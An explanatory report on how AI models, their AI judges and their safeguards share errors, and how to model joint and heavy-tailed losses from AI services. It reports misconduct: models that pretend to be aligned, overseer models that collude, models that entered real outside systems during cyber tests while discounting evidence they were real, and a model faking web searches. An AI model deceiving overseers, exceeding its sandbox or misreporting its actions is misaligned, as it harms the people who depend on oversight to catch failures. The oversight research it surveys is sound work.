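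Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement says little. Their measure, CAPA, starts from the observed agreement, including how much probability each model gives to each possible answer, and subtracts what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

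CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA. The trend was stronger for models with instruction tuning, which is later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Switching to a different architecture did not clearly weaken the trend. Since question difficulty explained little of it, similar training is a plausible cause, but Goel and colleagues call their analysis of causes preliminary.

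The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but newer ones still seem to fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems.

Training methods also matter because some of them are safeguards. Developers often justify their approach as defence in depth, meaning that several protections would all have to fail for harm to occur. This helps little if the protections all miss the same things, as two filters trained on the same examples might.

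To see how many weaknesses such protections share, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques, methods meant to make an AI system behave as people intend, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Cost: the technique is so expensive, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
- Jumps: AI capability becomes extreme or rises suddenly.
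- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- Spillover: narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

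| Technique | How it works | Exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's outputs and training favours the better ones | Jumps, deception, spillover, checking, generalisation |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI model does the rating, using written principles | Jumps, deception, collusion, spillover, checking, generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Jumps, deception, collusion, spillover, checking, generalisation |
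| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Jumps, collusion, spillover, checking, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity behind a concept such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | Cost, generalisation |

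The entries follow Dung and Mai's table, but their text is more pessimistic than the table in two places. They treat capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, and they acknowledge that the AIs in iterated amplification may deceive or collude.

The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) have nearly the same weaknesses, because all three depend on the same training pipeline. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, and the only weakness they share is generalisation. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the first three techniques carries high risk.

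This analysis is conceptual and contains no measurements. "Exposed" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques with the same entry might still fail on different occasions, and one entry may be far more probable than another, so the table is best read as a list of possible common causes. It also leaves out monitoring and other checks on finished systems, which are a large part of what a company relies on once a product is in service.

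### A common oversight process

Oversight can be a common cause of failure. If one monitor protects all ten services, a fault in it leaves all ten exposed. A single setting, for example, switched off Anthropic's biological-content classifiers for roughly 50,000 people. If the monitor is an AI model, it may also have the same blind spots as the model it checks.

Goel and colleagues found evidence for the second mechanism. They asked nine models to mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

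Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges who would provide the same information is

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

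The same bracket appears in the variance of a total loss, and it has the same effect here. With this correlation, no panel of judges, however large, could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The sample deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings. But even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

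For an overseer, the most dangerous joint error is to accept something false or harmful that another overseer has also accepted, since nothing then raises an alarm. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and measured it in 15 models that judged factual claims. If the two overseers wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

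P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Overseers from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for those from one family. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the models. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing families is largely illusory.

That conclusion may not hold for better safeguards. Their overseers made many errors, so a good part of the false agreement would have occurred even under independence. In a pair of accurate overseers the correlation accounts for nearly all of it. The two filters described earlier, which each miss one dangerous request in 20, show the difference:

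| Correlation between the filters' misses | Dangerous requests that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.26 | 1 in 67 |
| 0.36 | 1 in 51 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

Here, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a quarter of the joint misses. That is a useful reduction, but the pair still has six times as many joint misses as independent filters would. The correlations come from factual claims, so they only illustrate what might happen with dangerous requests.

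Gorbett and colleagues found that reading a model's internal activity, instead of its written verdict, did not make overseers more independent either. It reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but entirely because the readings were more accurate. Errors in the readings were at least as correlated as errors in the written verdicts.

Tests of AI models are a form of oversight too, and in 2026 several went wrong in a similar way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed similar events.

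Anthropic's cases had a common cause in the set-up. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The false belief that the environment was sealed arguably weakened two protections together, by removing the barrier around the test and giving the models a reason to think that caution was unnecessary. By Anthropic's account, the models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so the set-up was not the only cause.

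Similar outcomes don't show that the three companies' incidents had one cause. A shared test supplier or a copied configuration would be a common cause. If each company made its own mistake, the similarity would be a coincidence, or perhaps a sign that the whole industry had adopted the same weak practice. A risk assessor would treat these cases differently, because fixing a supplier's error protects all its customers, while separate mistakes have to be fixed at each company.

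### From benchmark errors to rare catastrophes

There are several reasons not to apply a correlation from one of these studies to the ten services.

The studies use several different measures. Kim and colleagues' 60% is the probability that two models choose the same wrong answer given that both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, which is what matters when two services can each cause a loss in a different way. CAPA also measures agreement between answers, though it adjusts for accuracy. Only the error correlations used by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues can be used directly in a formula for joint failure, and only for pairs.

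Chen shows how much the pairs can miss. The 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems. A Gaussian copula, a standard way to build a joint distribution from separate risks and their correlations, predicted 2.3% from the correlations of all the pairs. The gap was absent for two models and grew as Chen added more. One explanation is a small set of problems that defeat every model. If π is the share of such problems, and each of m models otherwise fails independently with probability a, then

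P(all fail) = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

The second term quickly shrinks toward zero as m grows, but π does not. The estimate is based on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen found similar gaps on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

How often models fail together also depends on the question format. Chen took 79 science questions that the models had never all got wrong in multiple-choice form and asked them again without the options. All the models failed on the same 10 (12.7%). When a large group of models has options to choose from, at least one will probably guess correctly even if none of them knows the answer. Real services mostly work without a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often those services fail together.

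Benchmarks can also overstate how often models fail together. A mistake in the answer key makes every correct model look wrong on the same question. The Fermi study found suspect answers in about 5.5% of its questions, but these were not the main source of shared error. More importantly, a wrong answer does not necessarily cause a loss, because a service may limit refunds or have a human reviewer who catches the mistake.

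The largest gap in this evidence is that benchmark errors and catastrophes are different kinds of event. Benchmark errors are common, harmless and mostly caused by hard questions. A catastrophe might start with a faulty update, a deliberate attack or a situation that no test included. Attackers don't choose inputs at random. Once they find one that defeats a model, they can try it on every service that uses the model. Benchmark results can be evidence that two systems have similar weaknesses, but they don't show how often someone will exploit them.

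Direct testing can't show whether an AI system and its safeguards fail together when the probabilities are very low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. For the ten services, the owner would need about 6,000 years without a breach to be 95% confident that the yearly probability of one is below 1 in 2,000.

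The measurements therefore give good reason not to assume independence, but they are poor evidence for any particular correlation between rare failures. They also don't provide a beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all similar components.

### When differences help

Several of the same studies show that using different models reduces joint failure. In the Fermi study, failures were much less correlated between models than within one. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting helped more when they mixed models. In their study, the choice of model mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

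Mixing models can also reduce accuracy if they differ in quality. Chen tried every group of three from a set of 15 models and found that, on hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

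Brand is a crude guide to how much two models differ. Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide by testing how well two models' answers compress together, after adjusting for length and for which characters appear. Answers that compress well together have more structure in common. They measured this for 38 models on open-ended chat prompts, then chose groups of five that looked most diverse and gave them unrelated benchmark questions. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and Tieman and Markou suggest this may be because there is little diversity to choose from.

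Checking code with a different method may help more than checking it with a different model. Ghanem argues that conventional program analysers and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they don't learn from the same data as the model that wrote the code. They cannot catch an error in the specification, because they check the program against it. Human reviewers bring other knowledge, but lose some of their independence if they read the AI's verdict before forming their own. Ghanem also proposes a test in which a company compares how often a checker misses the model's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else has planted. If the checker misses 15% of the model's own flaws and 5% of the planted ones, the model and the checker fail together three times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

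The owner of the ten services could reduce the risk of many failing together by moving five of them to a second base model. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of a bad year, as before, and each of its services then has a 50% chance of failing. If the bad years are independent, the probability of five or more failures drops from one year in 80 to about one in 680. If half of each model's bad years are also bad for the other, because the models share training data or a monitor, it drops only to about one in 146. Both are improvements, but they still break the owner's rule of one in 2,000.

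## What changes when a few extreme losses dominate?

The example so far assumes that every serious failure of the ten services costs exactly $100 million, but real losses vary, sometimes enormously. A faulty refund service might pay out a few million dollars before somebody notices, or it might run unchecked for a month. Losses are heavy-tailed if extreme values are frequent enough to dominate the total. When losses are heavy-tailed, a single failure can ruin the owner even if all ten services are independent.

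### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss X is greater than x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ

Here θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index, which measures how fast the probability of larger losses falls. A lower index means a heavier tail. A loss above $2 billion is a quarter as likely as a loss above $1 billion when the index is 2, and almost half as likely when it is 1.1.

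Whether the mean loss is finite depends on the tail index α. If the possible losses are sorted into bands, each reaching twice as high as the one before, then from one band to the next the losses double and their probability falls by a factor of 2^α. Each band therefore adds 2^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the previous one. When α is 2, each band adds half as much as the last, and the total soon levels off. When α is 1.1, each band adds 93% as much, so it takes many bands to get close to the mean. When α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and since the bands never end, the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, which quadruple from band to band, so it is infinite when α is 2 or less.

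If the cost of a failure instead follows a Pareto distribution with the same mean of $100 million, the expected loss for the ten services is still $10 million a year for any tail index above 1.

| Tail index | Median cost of a failure | Share of all losses from the worst 1% of failures | Chance that a failure costs over $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $84 million | 5% | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 2 | $71 million | 10% | 1 in 40,000 |
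| 1.5 | $53 million | 22% | 1 in 5,200 |
| 1.1 | $17 million | 66% | 1 in 2,200 |

The third column uses the formula p^(1 − 1/α), which gives the share of all losses that comes from the worst fraction p of events. For p = 0.01 and α = 1.1, that share is about 66%.

With an index of 1.1, one failure in 100 costs more than the $600 million the owner can absorb. If the services fail independently, such a failure happens in about one year in 1,000. When every failure cost $100 million, the total loss from independent services almost never exceeded $600 million in a year. The acceptance rule does not capture this difference because it limits the number of failures, not their cost.

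### Past averages are usually too low

An insurer who covers many companies like this one might collect a record of 50 failures. With an index of 1.1, there is a 61% chance that the record contains none of the worst 1% of failures. The other 99% cost about $35 million on average, so in that case the insurer would probably conclude that failures cost a third of what they really do, and would see nothing wrong in the record.

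Failures in the worst 1% cost $6.6 billion on average. One of that size would raise the insurer's average from $35 million to about $160 million, which is too high. The long-run average of such estimates is correct, but most of them are too low and a few are far too high.

When a few extreme losses dominate, more data does little to improve an estimate of the average loss. Halving the typical error takes four times as many observations if losses have a finite variance, but about 2,000 times as many if the tail index is 1.1. At an index of 1 or less, losses have no finite mean for the average to converge to, and Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the average may keep growing as the record gets longer.

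### One huge loss or many losses together

When independent losses are heavy-tailed, a very large total usually comes from one of them. Suppose two failures with a tail index of 1.1 together cost $2 billion. Either one cost about $2 billion or each cost about $1 billion. The probability that at least one of two failures costs more than $2 billion is about 0.5%, but the probability that both cost more than $1 billion is 0.003%, because that takes two rare losses. With bell-curve losses, two moderately bad losses are the more likely explanation.

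When failures share a cause, by contrast, ten ordinary ones can add up to a $1 billion year. Separate base models or staggered updates help against the shared cause, but they do little about a $1 billion loss from one runaway service. For that, the owner needs spending limits or a quick way to switch the service off.

AI risk can have both features, because models and their safeguards share causes of failure and a single failure can cause very large damage. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, argues that a failure in one AI component will rarely stay there, because other parts of a workflow depend on that component. Misuse can also lead to very large damage from a single failure, since an attacker may need a model's help only once.

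The same event can also be a common cause of many losses for one organization and a single extreme loss for another. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An insurer with many affected customers had many ordinary claims with one cause, while CrowdStrike had one extremely large failure. An assessor working for the developer of a base model may therefore need to model failures with a heavy tail, while the owner of ten services built on that model may need to model them with a common cause.

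### Value at Risk and expected shortfall

The earlier figures for Value at Risk and expected shortfall concerned the worst 1% of years, which corresponds to a level p of 0.99. For any loss L and level p, Value at Risk is

VaR_p(L) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ p

Expected shortfall averages the Value at Risk over all levels from p up to 1:

ES_p(L) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, from u = p to u = 1

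For a Pareto loss, the Value at Risk is θ × (1 − p)^(−1/α), and the expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times that. The multiplier is 1.5 when the index α is 3, 2 when it is 2, and 11 when it is 1.1. One failure with an index of 1.1 has a 99% Value at Risk of $598 million, which the owner could just afford, and a 99% expected shortfall of $6.6 billion. Both figures are correct, but only the expected shortfall reflects the size of losses beyond the Value at Risk.

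Expected shortfall is infinite when the tail index is 1 or less, so it can't be used for such losses. Value at Risk is always finite, which makes it the usual measure for losses with an infinite mean, even though the Value at Risk of combined losses can exceed the sum of their separate values.

### When pooling makes things worse

How does the Value at Risk of a total compare with the sum of the separate figures? Take n independent Pareto losses with the same θ and α. A very large total almost always comes from one loss, and any of the n could be the one, so for large x

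P(total > x) ≈ n × (θ/x)^α

Setting this equal to a small probability q and solving for x gives the extreme quantile of the total, θ × (n/q)^(1/α). Each separate loss has the quantile θ × (1/q)^(1/α), and there are n of them. Dividing the first by the sum of the others leaves

ratio ≈ n^(1/α − 1)

| Tail index | Ratio for ten losses |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
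| 0.8 | 1.78 |
| 0.65 | 3.45 |

At a tail index of 2, adding the ten quantiles overstates the extreme quantile of the total about threefold. At an index of 0.8, adding them understates it by almost half, even though the losses are independent. Both figures are limits for very small tail probabilities q. At the 99% level and an index of 2, the total's quantile is closer to half the sum of the ten quantiles than a third, because the nine ordinary losses still make up a noticeable part of the total.

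If all ten losses are always equal, the quantile of their total is exactly the sum of their separate quantiles, so the table also shows how much dependence matters. Independence cuts the extreme quantile by two-thirds at an index of 2, but by only 19% at 1.1. For the ten services, the loss that the owner exceeds once in 2,000 years is about $1.4 billion if they always fail together at equal cost and $1.1 billion if they are independent. If each failure instead costs a fixed $100 million, independence reduces that loss from $1 billion to $200 million.

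Below an index of 1, pooling is harmful at every size of loss. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that if X₁ to Xₙ are independent Pareto losses with the same infinite-mean distribution, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive and add up to 1, then

P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

for every x above the smallest possible loss. Earlier results of this kind mostly concerned the extreme tail. Take two companies that each face a loss of at least $1 million with an index of exactly 1. Alone, each has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. If they agree to split both losses equally, each has an 11.5% chance. Sharing halves the size of each loss but exposes each company to twice as many, and here the second effect is stronger. With an index of 2, the same agreement would reduce the chance from 1% to about 0.6%.

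The theorem also covers losses that occur only after a rare trigger, whether each loss has its own trigger or they share one. So if failures of the ten services caused losses with an infinite mean, the owner's total loss would be more likely to exceed any given amount with independent services than with services that always failed together with identical losses. This doesn't justify putting everything on one base model, because it assumes that a shared failure causes no more loss per service than a separate one. A fault that hits every service at once could easily cause more, for example because no working system is left to fall back on.

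According to Chen, Embrechts and Wang, the economist Rustam Ibragimov had already shown in 2005 that diversification also increases risk for another family of infinite-mean losses, the stable distributions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that each further step of diversification makes Pareto losses worse. If the Pareto amounts are profits instead, such as those from research projects, the same mathematics implies that spreading the investment is better for everyone.

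### How heavy are the tails in practice?

The closest data with many recorded losses concern cyber incidents. Chen and Wang list studies that put the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, which would mean an infinite mean. Some other risks have similar estimates:

- nuclear accidents: 0.6 to 0.7
- banks' operational losses: 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines
- cost overruns in information technology projects: 1 or less in the tail

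Of the eight estimates for banks, six are below 1, but only two are below it by a statistically significant margin.

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, also found indices below 1 across business sectors. They used a commercial database of about 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 (less than 3%) had both a known loss and the company details needed. Companies prefer not to publicise their losses, and known losses are probably larger than average.

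Two other studies show how much the source of the data matters. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses a database of cyber complaints in which more than 98% of losses are below €40,000.

The three percentages from the first of these allow a rough check on the index. They imply an index of 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million, and 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion. Both are below 1, but the tail seems to get lighter as losses grow, so an assessor who extended the first index to larger losses would exaggerate the largest ones. The last percentage is probably based on only a few events, so the true index beyond $1 billion could be above or below 1.

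Public figures for technology outages are mostly estimates for single large events. AI incident databases mostly collect press reports and seldom record a loss in money. Perrier considers AI loss data too scarce to fit a distribution and proposes borrowing one from a similar process, such as conventional warehouse automation. The assessor then adds a small probability of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose both that probability and the tail index, so the numbers that most affect the result are opinions. That may be unavoidable for now, but it means the result is not evidence that AI losses are heavy-tailed.

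Tests of AI models produce far more data than incidents do, but tail indices are hard to estimate from test data too. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of four models' answers to 30,000 prompts each. The raw scores suggested heavy tails, with indices of about 0.8 to 1.1. But toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, and many bad answers score just below that limit, which distorts the estimate. On a scale without the limit, the tails were light. A pilot with 2,000 prompts had also shown a large difference in tail shape between two versions of a model, but the difference almost disappeared with 30,000 prompts.

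Zhou's formula for the precision of such estimates implies that an analyst would need about 3,500 losses in the tail alone to reliably tell an index of 1.1 from an index of 1. If the tail is the largest 5% of losses, the full record would have to contain about 70,000 losses, compared with the 3,792 cyber losses that Malavasi and colleagues had. An estimate of 0.65 is easier to distinguish from 1, provided the recorded losses are representative.

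### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

A risk line also needs a probability, and for an AI model this may depend on behaviour too rare to appear in tests. A developer might test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to extrapolate from the small test to the much larger number of queries in use.

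They start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. Each query therefore has its own probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, which may be one in a million even if every observed answer was safe. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that these points lie close to a straight line.
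3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the factor is one half, and the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour about twice in a billion attempts. The worst of 1,000 then produces it once in 22,000 attempts, so a developer who stopped there would probably not have seen the behaviour. The worst of 10,000 produces it once in about 150 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in 12.

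Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000 simulated deployment queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. But the better method's average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was still about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that users send the same kinds of query as the testers.

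That assumption is the method's main weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. They attribute such errors to random noise, to tails that curve away from the straight line, and to rare kinds of prompt missing from the test set. Fitting the line more carefully can't correct for the missing prompts, because common prompts may carry no information about rare ones.

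Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may improve its score without becoming safer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure rare behaviour more directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and with 74% at least once when asked 10,000 times. To avoid making so many attempts, the researchers sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight each answer by how likely the real model was to give it. This method needs a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of compliance by several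 orders of magnitude.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to real use by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later observed 35.2. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

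*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes it practical to estimate very small probabilities by splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplying their conditional probabilities. The paper's results for extremely long or repetitive answers changed substantially with the distribution of prompts. A tail probability therefore depends on a model's users as well as the model, and the owner's 1% for the patient-questions service may not hold if different people start to use it.

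All these methods estimate how often a model misbehaves, but none estimates how large the resulting losses are. Even a perfect forecast of that frequency would therefore leave the tail index of the losses unknown.

### Real losses have an upper limit

An obvious objection to infinite means is that real losses are bounded, and a bounded loss has a finite mean. No company can lose more than all the money in the world, and no disaster can kill more people than exist.

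A distant upper bound on losses makes their mean finite, but its value can't be determined from data. One example is a distribution of losses with a tail index of 0.8 and a minimum of $1 million, cut off above some limit.

| Upper limit on one loss | Mean loss | Chance that a loss reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $16 million | 1 in 250 |
| $1 trillion | $75 million | 1 in 63,000 |
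| $100 trillion, about a year of world output | $195 million | 1 in 2.5 million |

Raising the limit on losses from $1 trillion to $100 trillion would almost certainly leave a record of 1,000 losses looking the same, but it makes the distribution's mean 2.6 times as high. The mean an assessor reports therefore depends mostly on the limit they chose. Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite, but defend infinite-mean models on the ground that they often fit the data better. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be certain that any real dataset comes from such a model.

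Spreading risk can make the total loss more variable even when losses have an upper limit. Ibragimov and Johan Walden showed in 2007 that this happens for some infinite-mean loss distributions cut off at a sufficiently high value. When the loss is human lives, the upper limit is the death of everyone, so having a limit is little comfort.

A low bound is more useful because it makes the mean depend much less on the extreme tail. Suppose an insurer pays at most $600 million per failure. With a tail index of 1.1 and a true average cost of $100 million, the insurer would pay about $40 million per failure on average. The owner, its customers or the public would bear the other $60 million.

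## How does a copula join separate risks, and how much does the choice matter?

To apply the acceptance rule, the owner of the ten services needs the probability of five or more failures in the same year, but has only ten separate failure probabilities. Insurers and banks usually solve this problem with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. An assessor can first describe each risk as well as the data allow, then describe how the risks depend on each other.

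The choice of copula can determine whether the estimated risk falls within the owner's limit. With a 1% failure probability for each service and a correlation of 0.3, two common copulas give probabilities that differ by a factor of about twelve, one above the limit and one below it.

### Sklar's theorem

In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution consists of the separate distributions and a copula that links them. Let Fᵢ(x) be the probability that loss i is at most x, and let F be the joint distribution of all n losses. Then there is a copula C for which

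F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

The inputs to C are numbers between 0 and 1. An input of 0.99 means a loss is at the 99th percentile of its own distribution, whether that is $1 million or $1 billion. The copula therefore deals only with percentiles, and the separate distributions give the dollar amounts. If the losses are independent, C multiplies its inputs together. If they always rise and fall together, C is the smallest of its inputs.

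The theorem also works in reverse, because any copula together with any separate distributions makes a valid joint distribution. Knowing the separate distributions therefore doesn't help in choosing a copula. For failures that either happen or don't, even a perfect record of them would fit many copulas, since it fixes C at only a few points.

### The steps

An assessor who uses a copula goes through four steps:

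1. Estimate each risk alone. For the ten services, this is a 1% chance of a $100 million loss, but it could equally be a heavy-tailed distribution.
2. Choose a copula and set its parameters, such as a correlation.
3. Simulate a year. The computer draws ten linked numbers between 0 and 1 from the copula and converts each into a loss. Here, a number below 0.01 means that the service fails.
4. Add up the losses, repeat for perhaps a million simulated years, and read off the distribution of the total.

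The owner needs the share of simulated years with five or more failures. Only the second step requires a judgement about dependence, and that judgement often has the least evidence behind it.

### A hidden condition and private luck

The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the bell curve. Its simplest version has one factor, a hidden condition that all the services share. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use it for the errors of language models. Each service j gets a score for the year,

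Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

where U is the shared condition, ξⱼ is the service's private luck, and both follow a standard bell curve. The number ρ is the correlation between any two scores. A service fails if its score is below −2.33, which happens in 1% of years.

For a given U, the services fail independently, each with probability

p(U) = Φ((−2.33 − √ρ × U) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. With ρ at 0.3, a bad shared condition raises the failure probability of every service:

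| Shared condition U | Years at least this bad | Chance that a given service fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.3% |
| −2 | 1 in 44 | 7% |
| −3 | 1 in 740 | 21% |
| −4 | 1 in 32,000 | 44% |

For a given value of U, the ten services fail independently, each with probability p(U). Averaging the probability of five or more failures over all values of U, by numerical integration, gives 0.00025, or about one year in 4,000. That is half the owner's limit of 0.0005, so the company passes.

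It passes by a smaller margin than it seems to. A correlation of about 0.36 would break the limit, and nobody can measure the correlation between rare failures that precisely.

The same formula explains why adding more models to a vote eventually stops helping. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if every model is right with probability α and the models have correlation ρ, even the best way of combining infinitely many of them is wrong with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ). For models that are each right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, this is about 3.5%, which is the share of cases where the shared condition is so bad that each model is more likely to be wrong than right.

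### Tail dependence

Tail dependence is the limiting probability that one risk is extreme given that another is. For two services with low scores in bad years, it is

λ = limit of C(u, u)/u as u falls to 0

where C(u, u) is the probability that both services are in their worst fraction u of years. For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.3, if one service has a year among its worst 1%, the other does too with probability 5.6%. For the worst 1 in 10,000 years, that probability is only 0.4%, and it keeps falling.

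A tail dependence of zero does not mean that risks are independent. At the 1-in-10,000 level, the probability of 0.4% is about 40 times the 0.01% that independent services would have. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* makes the same distinction. The usual measure of tail dependence considers only cases where both risks are equally extreme, but Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) proved in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* that for the Gaussian copula no other comparison would show more tail dependence.

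The Student t copula starts from the same scores but divides all of them by one shared random number, √(W/ν). Here W follows a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom. In a year when W is small, every score moves far from zero, so extreme results cluster. The tail dependence is

λ = 2 × t₍ν₊₁₎(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where t₍ν₊₁₎ is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With a correlation of 0.3 and four degrees of freedom, λ is about 0.16. However extreme the event, if it hits one service, the other is hit about one time in six. As *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) explains, the t and Gaussian copulas are close in the centre and become close in the tail only when ν is large. An assessor who looks at ordinary years could therefore struggle to tell them apart.

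### Uncorrelated services can still fail together

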